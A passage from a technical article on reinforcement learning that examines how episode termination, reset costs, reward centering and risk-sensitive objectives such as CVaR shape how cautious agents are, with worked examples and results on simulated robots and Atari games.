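A violation therefore reduces the expected return by about δV. For a robot that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.1 reduces it by about 10, and any δ above 0.02 outweighs a gain of 2. At γ = 0.9, δ must be above about 0.2 to outweigh the same gain. Unlike ordinary termination, which removes all future reward after any violation, this method can remove a little for a slight overload and a lot for a severe one.

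Ending the episode also needs less retuning than a fixed penalty. If an engineer doubles all the task rewards, the gain from a violation and the value of carrying on both double, so the same δ still deters the robot. The engineer would have to double a fixed penalty to keep the same deterrent.

The method still has a floor, because even when δ reaches 1, a violation lowers the return by only V, which may be far less than the motor is worth. While V is negative, as it is for the beginner whose effort penalties exceed its rewards, each violation raises the return. The method therefore depends on rewards that stay mostly positive, which is another reason to include an alive bonus.

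### When the time runs out

Episodes also end for reasons other than failure. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends a limit of 30 minutes per episode, in part because an agent can circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. The game could have continued past the limit, so the next state still has value. An algorithm that sets this value to zero treats the time limit as a random failure.

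Suppose an agent earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and every run stops after 100 steps. The true value of continuing is 100. If the agent's observations don't include the time, the run appears to end at random on one step in a hundred. The agent's value estimate then converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which is about 50. With P = 1 and p = 0.05, as in the first example, its estimate of the expected loss from the risky action falls from 5.05 to about 2.55. The agent will then take the risky action for a gain of 3, which it should refuse.

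The remedy is to bootstrap at the time limit as on any other step, which Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit exists only for convenience in training. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed match, the value after it should be zero, and the agent's observations need to include the time left. Gymnasium reports the two kinds of ending with separate flags, "terminated" and "truncated", so that the learning code can handle them differently.

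The opposite mistake is to bootstrap from the state after a real crash. The agent never acts from that state, so no data correct the network's estimate of its value. If that estimate happens to be high, the agent can learn to prefer crashing.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the algorithm never treats death as the end of an episode, so the value of the next game counts toward the current one. The agents earn reward only for reaching situations they can't yet predict. They still learned to avoid dying, because death took them back to the beginning of the game, which they had already seen many times.

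## Continuing tasks: failure followed by a reset

In a continuing task, a simulated robot that falls goes back to a starting position, receives a reset penalty, and keeps collecting rewards. It therefore loses only the penalty, plus any difference in value between where it was and where it restarts, rather than all its future rewards.

Write c for the reset cost, V for the value of carrying on without a failure, and V₀ for the value of carrying on from the starting position. An agent should take a risky action that earns g more and fails with probability p when

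g > p(c + V − V₀).

When failure ended the episode, the right side was p(P + V). If the agent can expect the same return from either position, V and V₀ cancel, so only a reset cost above g/p deters it.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, to continuing tasks with a small change to the code. The adapted version records a step from the last state before the fall to the first state after the reset, rather than a step into a terminal state. The target for the value estimate then includes the value of the starting position instead of zero.

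An alive bonus also loses most of its effect. In an episodic task, a bonus of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 deters falls as much as a penalty of 100. In a continuing task, the robot misses the bonus only on the step when it falls, so the fall lowers its return by 1.

### Average reward per step

Researchers usually judge a policy in a continuing task by its average reward per step over a very long run, also known as its reward rate:

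r(π) = lim (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T grows.

As Hisaki and Ono (2024) explain in *RVI-SAC*, this measure needs a reset if the agent can fail. Without one, the agent receives zero forever after a failure, which brings the average to zero no matter how well it did before.

Suppose a cautious gait earns a reward of 4 per step and never falls. A fast gait earns 5 per step but falls every 40 steps, with a penalty of c for each fall, so it averages 5 − c/40. The fast gait is better whenever c is below 40. With a penalty of 10 it averages 4.75, and with a penalty of 100 it averages 2.5. The threshold equals the extra reward the robot collects between falls, so if the fast gait fell only every 4,000 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000 to make the cautious gait better.

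If a fall ended the episode instead, the fast gait would have a return of about 166 at γ = 0.99, compared with 400 for the cautious gait. An agent trained episodically would therefore learn the cautious gait even with no penalty for falling.

Many agents in continuing tasks still maximize discounted rewards. Discounting raises the threshold to about 49 at γ = 0.99 and 600 at γ = 0.9, because the fall comes at the end of each 40-step stretch.

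The fast gait is the right choice if a fall really costs the owner 10. If the owner loses 500, its true average is −7.5 per step, and a robot trained with a reset cost of 10 is reckless. (The average also says nothing about how unevenly the losses fall, which long-run CVaR is meant to capture.)

### Robots that fall more often and earn more

Wan and colleagues tested how much difference this makes with five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot earns reward for moving forward. If it falls or flips over, the simulator resets it with a penalty of 10. They trained each robot ten times with each of four algorithms (SAC, PPO, DDPG and TD3), for 3 million steps each time. They also trained agents on an episodic version, in which only the rewards before a reset counted, and then ran the policies from both versions for 10,000 steps in the continuing task.

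The results for SAC were:

| Robot | Reward rate, continuing training | Reward rate, episodic training | Resets, continuing training | Resets, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

After training on the continuing task, the humanoid fell about once every 61 steps. Each fall carried a penalty of 10, so falling lowered its reward rate by only 0.16 per step. The penalty is small enough in this task that even random movements earn about 4.6 per step.

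Training on the continuing version of a task gave a higher reward rate in 16 of the 20 algorithm-task combinations, but more resets in only 13. The increase in resets was clearest on Humanoid and Walker2d, where every algorithm learned to fall more often. On HalfCheetah, all four algorithms had fewer resets on average.

Wan and colleagues then compared reset costs of 1 and 100. They left the cost itself out of the reward rates, so that the rates show only what the robots earned by moving. For SAC:

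| Robot | Reward rate, cost 1 | Reward rate, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14.99 | 14.53 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ant | 7.61 | 6.67 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Hopper | 4.07 | 4.26 | 50.2 | 35.4 |
| Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| Walker2d | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76.4 | 197.8 |

The humanoid nearly stopped falling and lost almost no reward. It also earned more than the episodically trained humanoid and fell about as rarely. This suggests that the low reset penalty caused the frequent falls, and that counting rewards after a reset doesn't have to lead to them.

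The two tables together give a rough idea of when frequent falls are worthwhile. Before subtracting reset costs, the humanoid trained at a reset cost of 10 earned about 8.17 per step, 0.56 more than the one trained at a cost of 100. Over 10,000 steps, that amounts to about 5,600 more reward for 161 more falls, or about 35 per extra fall. The policy that falls every 61 steps is therefore better at the stated cost of 10, and it is worse only if a fall really costs more than about 35, which the robot earns in four or five steps. A fall that damaged a real humanoid would surely cost more than that.

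In Walker2d, SAC's resets instead rose from 76.4 to 197.8 at the higher penalty, but the standard errors are 69 and 133, so chance could explain the difference. Performance worsened more clearly in Ant, where the reward rate fell from 7.13 to 4.60 with DDPG and from 6.88 to 4.33 with TD3, and both agents flipped over slightly more often.

A perfect learner would never show such results. Let r₁ and f₁ be the reward rate before reset costs and the falls per step of the best policy at a cost of 1, and r₂ and f₂ the same for a cost of 100. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own cost:

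1. r₁ − f₁ ≥ r₂ − f₂
2. r₂ − 100f₂ ≥ r₁ − 100f₁

Adding the two lines gives f₁ ≥ f₂, and the first line then gives r₁ ≥ r₂. A higher reset cost therefore cannot increase falls or reward. In the experiments, however, resets rose in five of 20 combinations and the reward rate in nine. The reset cost evidently also affects how well the algorithms learn, and Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers have to tune it like any other training setting.

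### Choosing the reset cost

Farrahi and Mahmood trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, using continuing SAC with no penalty for resets. Hopper received its normal reward, which is 1 for every step on which it doesn't fall, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. It learned to dive forward, fall, and dive again after the reset, because diving is faster than hopping. Its average reward was higher than that of episodic SAC in most runs, but its total reward between resets was less than 1,000, roughly what Hopper gets in a normal episode for standing still.

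With the constant reward removed and a penalty of 500 for each fall, the continuing version did as well as the episodic one. The penalty was 100 for Walker2d and 50 for Ant and Humanoid.

The results on Ant are a reason not to set a very high reset cost. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021), an earlier source of the reset-cost method, reports that its algorithm's performance hardly depended on the cost, except on Humanoid, where costs of 200 and 500 lowered it. But performance alone can be misleading. In Wan and colleagues' test with SAC, the humanoid's number of falls changed by a factor of almost 100 while its reward rate barely changed.

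In Hisaki and Ono's method, the engineer chooses a limit on how often resets may happen, and the algorithm adjusts the reset cost during training to meet it. In the gait example, a limit of one fall per 1,000 steps rules out the fast gait, even if it earned 50 per step. If someone rescales the rewards, the limit can stay the same, whereas a fixed reset cost would have to be rescaled too. But the limit counts all falls equally, so it gives the robot no more incentive to avoid falling down the stairs than to avoid falling on grass.

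### Lost lives in Atari

Wan and colleagues ran the same comparison on six Atari games, with DQN, SAC and PPO. They replaced every reward with its sign and subtracted 1 for each lost life, and the game restarted when all lives were gone. Unlike most Atari researchers, they used these modified rewards for both training and evaluation.

Continuing training gave a higher reward rate than episodic training in 17 of 18 combinations of algorithm and game, and more restarts in 15. In Seaquest, DQN's reward over 10,000 steps was 455 after episodic training and 847 after continuing training, while its restarts rose from 10.6 to 24.8. In Ms. Pac-Man, its reward rose from 1,258 to 1,432 and its restarts from 32.2 to 54.1. SAC on Breakout had fewer restarts after continuing training, 64.2 compared with 202.8 after episodic training.

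In Ms. Pac-Man, these agents' penalty for losing a life is the same size as their reward for eating one pellet. Dying to eat two pellets is therefore worthwhile, as long as the restart doesn't put the agent somewhere worse. It would usually be a terrible choice for a player who wants the highest score in one game, because losing the last life ends all further scoring.

### Reward offsets and reward centering

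In a continuing task, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as failure steps get it too. With 100 added, the two gaits average 104 and 105 − c/40, so the threshold for c is still 40.

But the added constant harms learning. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, all 20 combinations of robot and algorithm did worse, even after they subtracted the 100 from the results before comparing them. The loss ranged from 21% to 137% of the agent's advantage over random movement, so some agents ended up worse than random.

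The reason is that a discounted value consists mostly of a part that is the same in every state:

value of a state = r(π)/(1 − γ) + a part that differs between states.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states in a loop, A, B and C. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network that is wrong by 2% can easily get their order wrong. Adding 100 to every reward would raise all three values by 10,000.

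Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward before the agent learns from it. The simplest version updates the estimate after every step:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄),

where β is a small step size. In the example, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. For algorithms that learn about one policy from another policy's experience, this simple average estimates the wrong policy's reward. Naik and colleagues therefore update R̄ with the temporal-difference error instead.

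With this version, adding 100 to every reward changed the results for the same robots by less than 8%. Centering also helped without an added constant, and on Humanoid it roughly doubled the advantage over random movement for DDPG and TD3. Centering shifts the rewards for a fall and an ordinary step by the same amount, so it preserves the gap the designer set between them, which deters the agent from falling.

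Centering also makes it more practical to use high discount factors, which give more weight to late failures. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for SAC on Humanoid, the agent's advantage over random movement fell by 68% without centering and by 9% with it. Naik and colleagues warn against centering in episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from the rewards can change the best policy.

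### When nothing resets the agent

Some continuing tasks don't reset the agent after a failure, and a fallen Hopper can't stand up again without outside help. Wan and colleagues left Hopper out of their tests without resets because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if one mistake during learning may trap the agent permanently.

If the agent receives the lowest possible reward, r_min, on every step after such a failure, the value of its state is r_min/(1 − γ), the worst possible, whatever it does next. For example, a wrecked robot whose motors are still running would gain no extra reward by switching them off before they start a fire.

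When the agent fails, it loses the difference between its current value and this worst value, and discounting can make that difference small. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 per delivery minus 1 for each step the trip takes. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 per trip and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

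They use this to argue that the expected return is the wrong goal, but the main problem in this example is how far ahead the agent looks. If the robot receives the points on delivery, then at γ = 0.99 the expected discounted return is about 778 for the direct route and 363 for the safe one, so the agent takes the direct route. Without discounting, the safe route has the higher expected total after about 1,900 steps, by which time a robot on the direct route has an 85% chance of having been destroyed. Over an endless run, the average reward per step is 4 for the safe route and 0 for the direct one. A discount factor of 0.9995 also makes the safe route better, but 0.999 doesn't.

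Even when every state is recoverable, agents learn badly without resets. Wan and colleagues added rare random resets to a task in which a snake-like robot swims, and SAC's advantage over random movement grew almost fifteenfold. The resets kept the robot near its starting position, so it had far fewer situations to learn about. Farrahi and Mahmood saw a simulated arm spend long periods sitting still or pressed against its joint limit without resets.

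### Agents that learn to reset themselves

One way to avoid irrecoverable states is to train the agent to undo what it does. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting state.

Before the robot takes an action chosen by the forward policy, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that the robot can still reset after the action. If the value is below a threshold, the algorithm blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

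In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method used half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. With a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned more reward.

The method blocks the action instead of penalizing it, so it needs no estimate of how large a penalty must be. But the reset policy first has to learn which states are dangerous, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot must visit such a state, or a similar one, to learn this. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, as a capped penalty would, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

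Letting agents choose when to reset works less well. Wan and colleagues removed the automatic resets and let agents choose the probability of a reset on each step, with the usual penalty of 10 per reset. Several agents did about as well as before, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid. DDPG's policy reset about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and earned less reward than random actions do with automatic resets.

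### Rewards that compound

An agent can also be ruined gradually, when each gain or loss is proportional to its current wealth. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) study a game in which an agent starts with 100 and bets a fraction F of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. It wins 50% of the bet on heads and loses 40% on tails.

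Betting everything raises expected wealth by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. The expected value grows only because a few very lucky players become enormously rich.

In 100 runs of 1,000 tosses each, a policy trained with PPO on this game left the median player with 0.00025. Over a million runs, the mean was about 48,000. No loss is hidden from this agent, and its policy does well on average with every loss counted, so it isn't reckless in the sense used so far. Someone who can play only once would still be unhappy with the policy, because the typical result is close to zero.

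Maximizing the average reward per step doesn't help, because that measure also takes the expected value first. What does help is to reward the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The expected change per toss is

½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F),

which is highest at F = 0.25, where a typical player gains about 0.6% per toss. PPO trained this way reached a median of 5,645. The logarithm also has no floor: losing half of one's wealth costs the same at 100 as at 1, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

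The logarithm suits this game because wealth grows by multiplication. For tasks with unknown dynamics, Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable curve from recorded returns. This gave a median of 17,517 in the coin game but only a slight improvement on cart-pole, a standard pole-balancing test. Their 2026 paper describes two other methods. One adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the objective, and the other repeats the same choice many times within an episode so that the agent experiences the compounding. All three methods have so far worked only in fairly simple environments. The learned curve also depends only on the return so far, while in a harder task the right curve might depend on the agent's state and actions as well.

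## Risk-sensitive objectives and how they are learned

Risk-sensitive objectives make an agent careful in many kinds of tasks, as the logarithm of wealth did in the coin-tossing game. They rank policies by their mean return and also by the spread of their returns or their worst returns, so the agent gives up some average reward to make bad outcomes rarer or milder.

A dislike of risk can cancel a floor's bias toward gambles, even when the agent never finds out how large the real loss was.

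### Three objectives applied to one gamble

In the earlier example, the return Z is always 1 for the safe action. For the risky action, Z is 3 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. Clipping losses at −1 raises the risky action's mean return from −7.3 to 2.6.

One alternative to maximizing the mean is to subtract a multiple of the variance from it:

E[Z] − λVar(Z).

The cut gamble has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44, so at λ = 1 it scores 2.6 − 1.44 = 1.16. This is still above 1, so the agent gambles unless λ exceeds about 1.11. Variance also penalizes outcomes above the mean. An action that pays either 1 or 11 with equal probability has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so at λ = 1 it scores −19. The agent would choose a guaranteed 1 instead, even though the other action never pays less than that.

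The entropic objective is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)].

As Z falls, exp(−βZ) grows increasingly fast, so a loss twice as large counts for more than twice as much. The curves h and symlog instead shrink large losses. A small β gives roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and a very large β roughly the worst case. At β = 1 the cut gamble scores 1.15, and the agent refuses it once β exceeds log 3, or about 1.10.

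Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the risky action's outcomes are all disasters, so its CVaR is −100 if losses are counted in full and −1 if they are clipped. The safe action's CVaR is 1 in both cases.

| Objective | Safe action | Risky action, losses in full | Risky action, losses cut at −1 | Choice with losses cut |
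|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −7.3 | 2.6 | risky |
| Mean minus variance | 1 | −962 | 1.16 | risky |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 1 | −1,917 | −0.28 | safe |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 1 | −97.7 | 1.15 | risky |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 1 | −98.8 | 0.15 | safe |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | −100 | −1 | safe |

A sufficiently risk-averse agent can therefore choose the safe action even when losses are clipped. CVaR leads to that choice here because the clipped reward for a disaster is still lower than the reward for the safe action, and because disasters are common enough to make up the worst tenth of outcomes. With α above 0.2, the average includes too many good outcomes and the agent chooses the risky action again.

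The drawback is that the agent also refuses good gambles. An action that yields 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 90, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, so the agent prefers an action that always yields 1.

### CVaR as a limit on gains

Most algorithms for CVaR start from a second formula for the same quantity:

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/α }.

Here (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below a threshold b, or zero if it doesn't. For the cut gamble at α = 0.1, a threshold of 0 gives an average shortfall of 0.1 and a score of 0 − 0.1/0.1 = −1. Every threshold from −1 to 3 gives the same score. Thresholds outside that range give lower scores (a threshold of −2 gives −2, and a threshold of 5 gives −19), so the maximum is −1, as before.

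For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimize the average shortfall below b, which is the same as maximizing the mean of min(Z, b), the return with an upper limit at b. An upper limit favours caution, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and this is why CVaR is cautious. Unlike reward clipping, CVaR limits the total return rather than individual rewards, and it has no lower limit.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family that contains all three objectives. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

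max over b of { b + E[u(Z − b)] },

where u is a curve that sets the attitude to risk. Choosing u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR, u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β gives the entropic objective, and u(t) = t − λt² gives the mean minus λ times the variance. The last curve turns downward once t passes 1/(2λ), which is why that objective penalizes good surprises.

### Why a CVaR agent has to remember its past rewards

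An agent that maximizes its mean return can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option. Its best action therefore depends only on the current state. An agent that maximizes CVaR has to consider past rewards, because they affect whether a bad result now would put the whole run among the worst ones.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-step task. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, and the goal is to maximize CVaR at α = 0.25.

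The agent's worst quarter of runs averages 0.5 whether it always gambles or always takes the certain 0.5. If it gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the certain 0.5 after a first reward of 1, it ends with 0 an eighth of the time and 1.5 otherwise, so its worst quarter averages 0.75. No policy that ignores the first reward can match this.

The remedy is to store one extra number with the state. Call it the budget b, which is what the agent still needs to collect to reach its threshold. Since Z = r + γZ′, where Z′ is the return from the next step on,

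(b − Z)⁺ = γ(b′ − Z′)⁺, with b′ = (b − r)/γ.

The shortfall from now on is γ times the shortfall from the next step on, measured against the new budget. Dividing the remaining need by γ puts it in the next step's units. With the budget as part of the state, the agent can work step by step again. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit this construction to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott.

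In the two-step task, the best starting budget is 1.5. After a first reward of 0, the agent still needs 1.5. The gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.375, while the safe option gives a certain 0.5 and leaves a shortfall of 1, so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 1, it needs only 0.5, which the safe option guarantees.

Wang and colleagues use the budget to turn standard algorithms into risk-sensitive ones:

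1. Add the budget to the state and update it after every reward.
2. Replace the rewards with a single one at the end of the episode, u applied to the final reward minus the remaining budget.
3. Train a standard algorithm on this modified task, so that it learns the value of each starting budget.
4. Start each episode with the budget b that maximizes b plus its estimated value.

They tested two versions on the two-step task, one based on an algorithm that explores by assuming the best about untried actions and one based on policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. Over ten runs each, the average CVaR at α = 0.25 was 0.75 for the first and 0.71 for the second, compared with 0.5 for the best policy without a budget. At α = 0.5 it was 1.12 for both, compared with 1.0. The average mean minus variance was 1.07 for the first and 1.06 for the second, compared with 0.95.

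The entropic objective was the exception, since its best policy didn't need a budget. Because exp(−β(r + Z′)) = exp(−βr) · exp(−βZ′), a past reward multiplies the scores of all options by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

With neural networks, three policy-gradient methods all reached the optimum of 0.75 after about 8,000 training steps. They usually settled first at 0.5, after about 2,000 steps, with a policy that ignores the budget. The task has only two steps, so the results show that the method works, but not how well it would work on a robot.

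### Plans that the agent would later abandon

Suppose the agent in the two-step task receives a 0 and then recalculates CVaR for the rest of the run as if it were starting afresh. The worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes give a reward of 0, so the certain 0.5 looks better and the agent drops its plan. An agent that always recalculates chooses the safe option every time, and its CVaR over whole runs is 0.5 when it could have been 0.75.

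CVaR is inconsistent over time in this sense. The budget solves the problem by holding the agent to the threshold it chose at the start, though the owner may not want the resulting behavior. When an agent is so far behind that no outcome can reach its threshold, the upper limit no longer has any effect, and the agent ranks its actions by their plain mean. If training also clips losses at −1, the agent then chooses the gamble in the table.

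Nested risk measures avoid the inconsistency by applying the risk measure ρ again at every step:

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …))).

The agent then always values the future the same way, and there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) applies this approach to the whole family described above.

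But the nested value can be far from any likely outcome, and an agent that uses it may turn down almost anything. Suppose that on each of ten steps, the agent has an independent 10% chance of losing 10. The worst tenth of its runs lose 28.5 on average. A nested CVaR at α = 0.1 instead takes the worst tenth of each step in turn and gives −100, which requires ten losses in a row and has a probability of one in ten billion.

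Muni and colleagues likewise describe nested policies as often too conservative and harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues add that nested policies can sometimes be too risky, and they leave the choice between the two kinds of objective to the user. The static objective (CVaR of the total return) is closer to what matters to an owner whose financial losses add up over a whole run. An owner who needs the agent to be safe at every moment, regardless of what has happened earlier in the run, has more reason to accept the nested objective.

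### A learning signal at every step

The 2011 construction has a practical weakness because the agent gets no feedback until the end of the run, when it finds out whether the return fell short. The problem is worse if the task has no end, because each update sets the value of a state and budget to γ times the value of the next state and budget, with no reward added. Muni and colleagues prove that if the estimates start within any fixed range, as they would in a table of zeros, they all shrink to zero and the agent learns nothing.

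Their solution is to add a reward at every step without changing the objective. In terms of the budget, the new reward is

b⁺ − (b − r)⁺,

where b⁺ is b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the amount by which the latest reward reduces what the agent still needs. An agent that needs 1.5 and receives 1 gets a learning reward of 1. An agent that needs 0.5 and receives 1.5 gets only 0.5, because anything beyond its need doesn't count. An agent that is already 3 ahead and then loses 10 gets −7.

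Since (b − r)⁺ equals γ times the next budget's positive part, the second term on each step cancels the first term on the next in the discounted sum, leaving the starting b⁺ minus the final shortfall. The starting b⁺ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

With this reward, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. The agent can also learn about every budget from the same step, because after it observes a reward, it can work out how each possible budget would have changed. The fraction α is used only to choose the starting budget, so one training run covers every level of caution.

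Muni and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a robot must reach a goal. Each move carries a penalty of 1, entering a crater carries a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They divided the budget into 5,000 levels, trained with ten random seeds, and simulated 10,000 runs at each of several values of α from 0.01 to 1. At α = 1 the objective is the ordinary mean.

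As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst runs improved. Somewhere between α = 0.5 and 0.6 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The penalty for a crater was 10 throughout, so changing the objective made the robot more cautious without the larger penalty that would otherwise have been needed. Policies learned from experience gave nearly the same results as those calculated from a known model of the grid, except at values of α near the switch.

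The guarantee for a grid of budget levels weakens as α shrinks, because the CVaR formula divides errors by α. For example, with rewards as low as −10 and γ = 0.95, 5,000 levels would be 0.08 apart. The theory then guarantees the values to within about 1.5, but CVaR at α = 0.1 only to within about 15. In the experiment, the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer. All the tests used tables, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work.

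### Learning the whole distribution of returns

An agent can calculate any of these objectives from the distribution of its returns. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns this distribution for each action instead of only its mean. One such method, C51, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced returns. It requires a known range of returns, and the bottom of that range acts as a floor because C51 cannot represent returns below it.

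Quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced one called QR-DQN in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. To estimate the return that 5% of outcomes fall below, the algorithm moves its estimate up by 0.05 units when an outcome is higher and down by 0.95 units when it is lower. These moves cancel out on average when 5% of outcomes lie below the estimate. For the risky action, the estimate falls to about −100.

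Like the error clipping in DQN, this rule limits how far one disaster can move an estimate. DQN with error clipping values the risky action at 2.89, although the true mean is −7.3. QR-DQN also clips errors, but with ten quantiles and a limit of 1, its lowest estimate settles at −99.5 and the others between 2.4 and 3.0. The average of all ten is −7.4. Quantile learning therefore keeps the updates small while still capturing the size of the loss, provided the reward is not clipped first.

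An agent that learns too few quantiles can still miss a rare disaster. If the disaster happened one time in a hundred, the lowest of the ten estimates would settle at about 2.8, and none of the estimates would reflect the disaster.

### Risk-averse policies on Atari

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed set of quantiles. Their agent, IQN, takes any fraction between 0 and 1 as input and outputs the return at that quantile. It normally averages these returns over fractions drawn from the whole range. To maximize CVaR at α = 0.1, it draws fractions only from 0 to 0.1, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

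They tried several attitudes to risk on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders, and judged every agent by its ordinary average score. Two risk-averse policies, one of them CVaR at α = 0.1, did much better than the standard agent in Asterix and Assault. The CVaR policy did somewhat worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking policy did clearly worse than the standard agent in three of the six.

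Dabney and colleagues do not settle why an agent gets a higher average by aiming for something else, but they suggest that aversion to risk may encourage it to stay alive longer, which often leads to more points. Random play does not end with a negative score in any of the six games. A bad outcome there mostly means dying early and missing later points, so the results reflect the loss from termination much more than any aversion to large penalties.

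Dabney and colleagues don't say whether they clipped rewards, but they very probably did. IQN builds on the 2015 version of DQN, which clipped rewards, and its remaining settings follow QR-DQN. Settings in later papers also suggest clipping. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) lists a clipping bound of 1 for an agent that combines IQN with Rainbow, and *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a maximum absolute reward of 1 for variants of QR-DQN.

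Across all 57 games, risk-neutral IQN reached a median of 218% of the human score, compared with 79% for DQN and 193% for QR-DQN. In Skiing it scored −9,289, close to the clipped Double DQN agent's −9,022. Learning the whole distribution of returns did not help in this game, where missed gates barely show up in the distribution if the rewards were clipped.

IQN's handling of risk also has a flaw. At each step, the agent applies CVaR to future rewards and ignores those it has already collected. In the two-step task, it would always take the certain 0.5, just like the agent that keeps recalculating. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that such agents optimize neither the static nor the nested objective. Adding the budget to the state fixes this for distributional methods as well, as in a 2025 method that Muni and colleagues cite.

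### Few samples and unnoticed successes

An agent trained to improve its worst tenth of episodes learns mostly from those episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, only 100 are in the worst tenth and 10 in the worst hundredth.

Chen (2026) measures this cost in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, for small tasks with a fixed number of steps. Regret is the total amount by which an agent's policies fall short of the best possible CVaR while it learns. With S states, A actions and K episodes, the main term of the regret grows in proportion to

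√(SAK/α).

Dividing this by K gives the average shortfall per episode. Reaching the same average at α = 0.01 takes about ten times as many episodes as at α = 0.1. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can avoid this growth on the hardest tasks.

Before Chen's proof, the best general bound for the same algorithm had α outside the square root, which would have meant a hundred times as many episodes. The better rate was known to hold only if returns were spread smoothly over their range, but Chen shows that this condition isn't needed. A disaster with a fixed size breaks the condition because it puts positive probability on a single return.

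However, this result applies to the long run, because other terms in the bound matter more at first. Under Chen's conditions, the main term is guaranteed to dominate only after about 1.6 billion episodes for a task with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.1.

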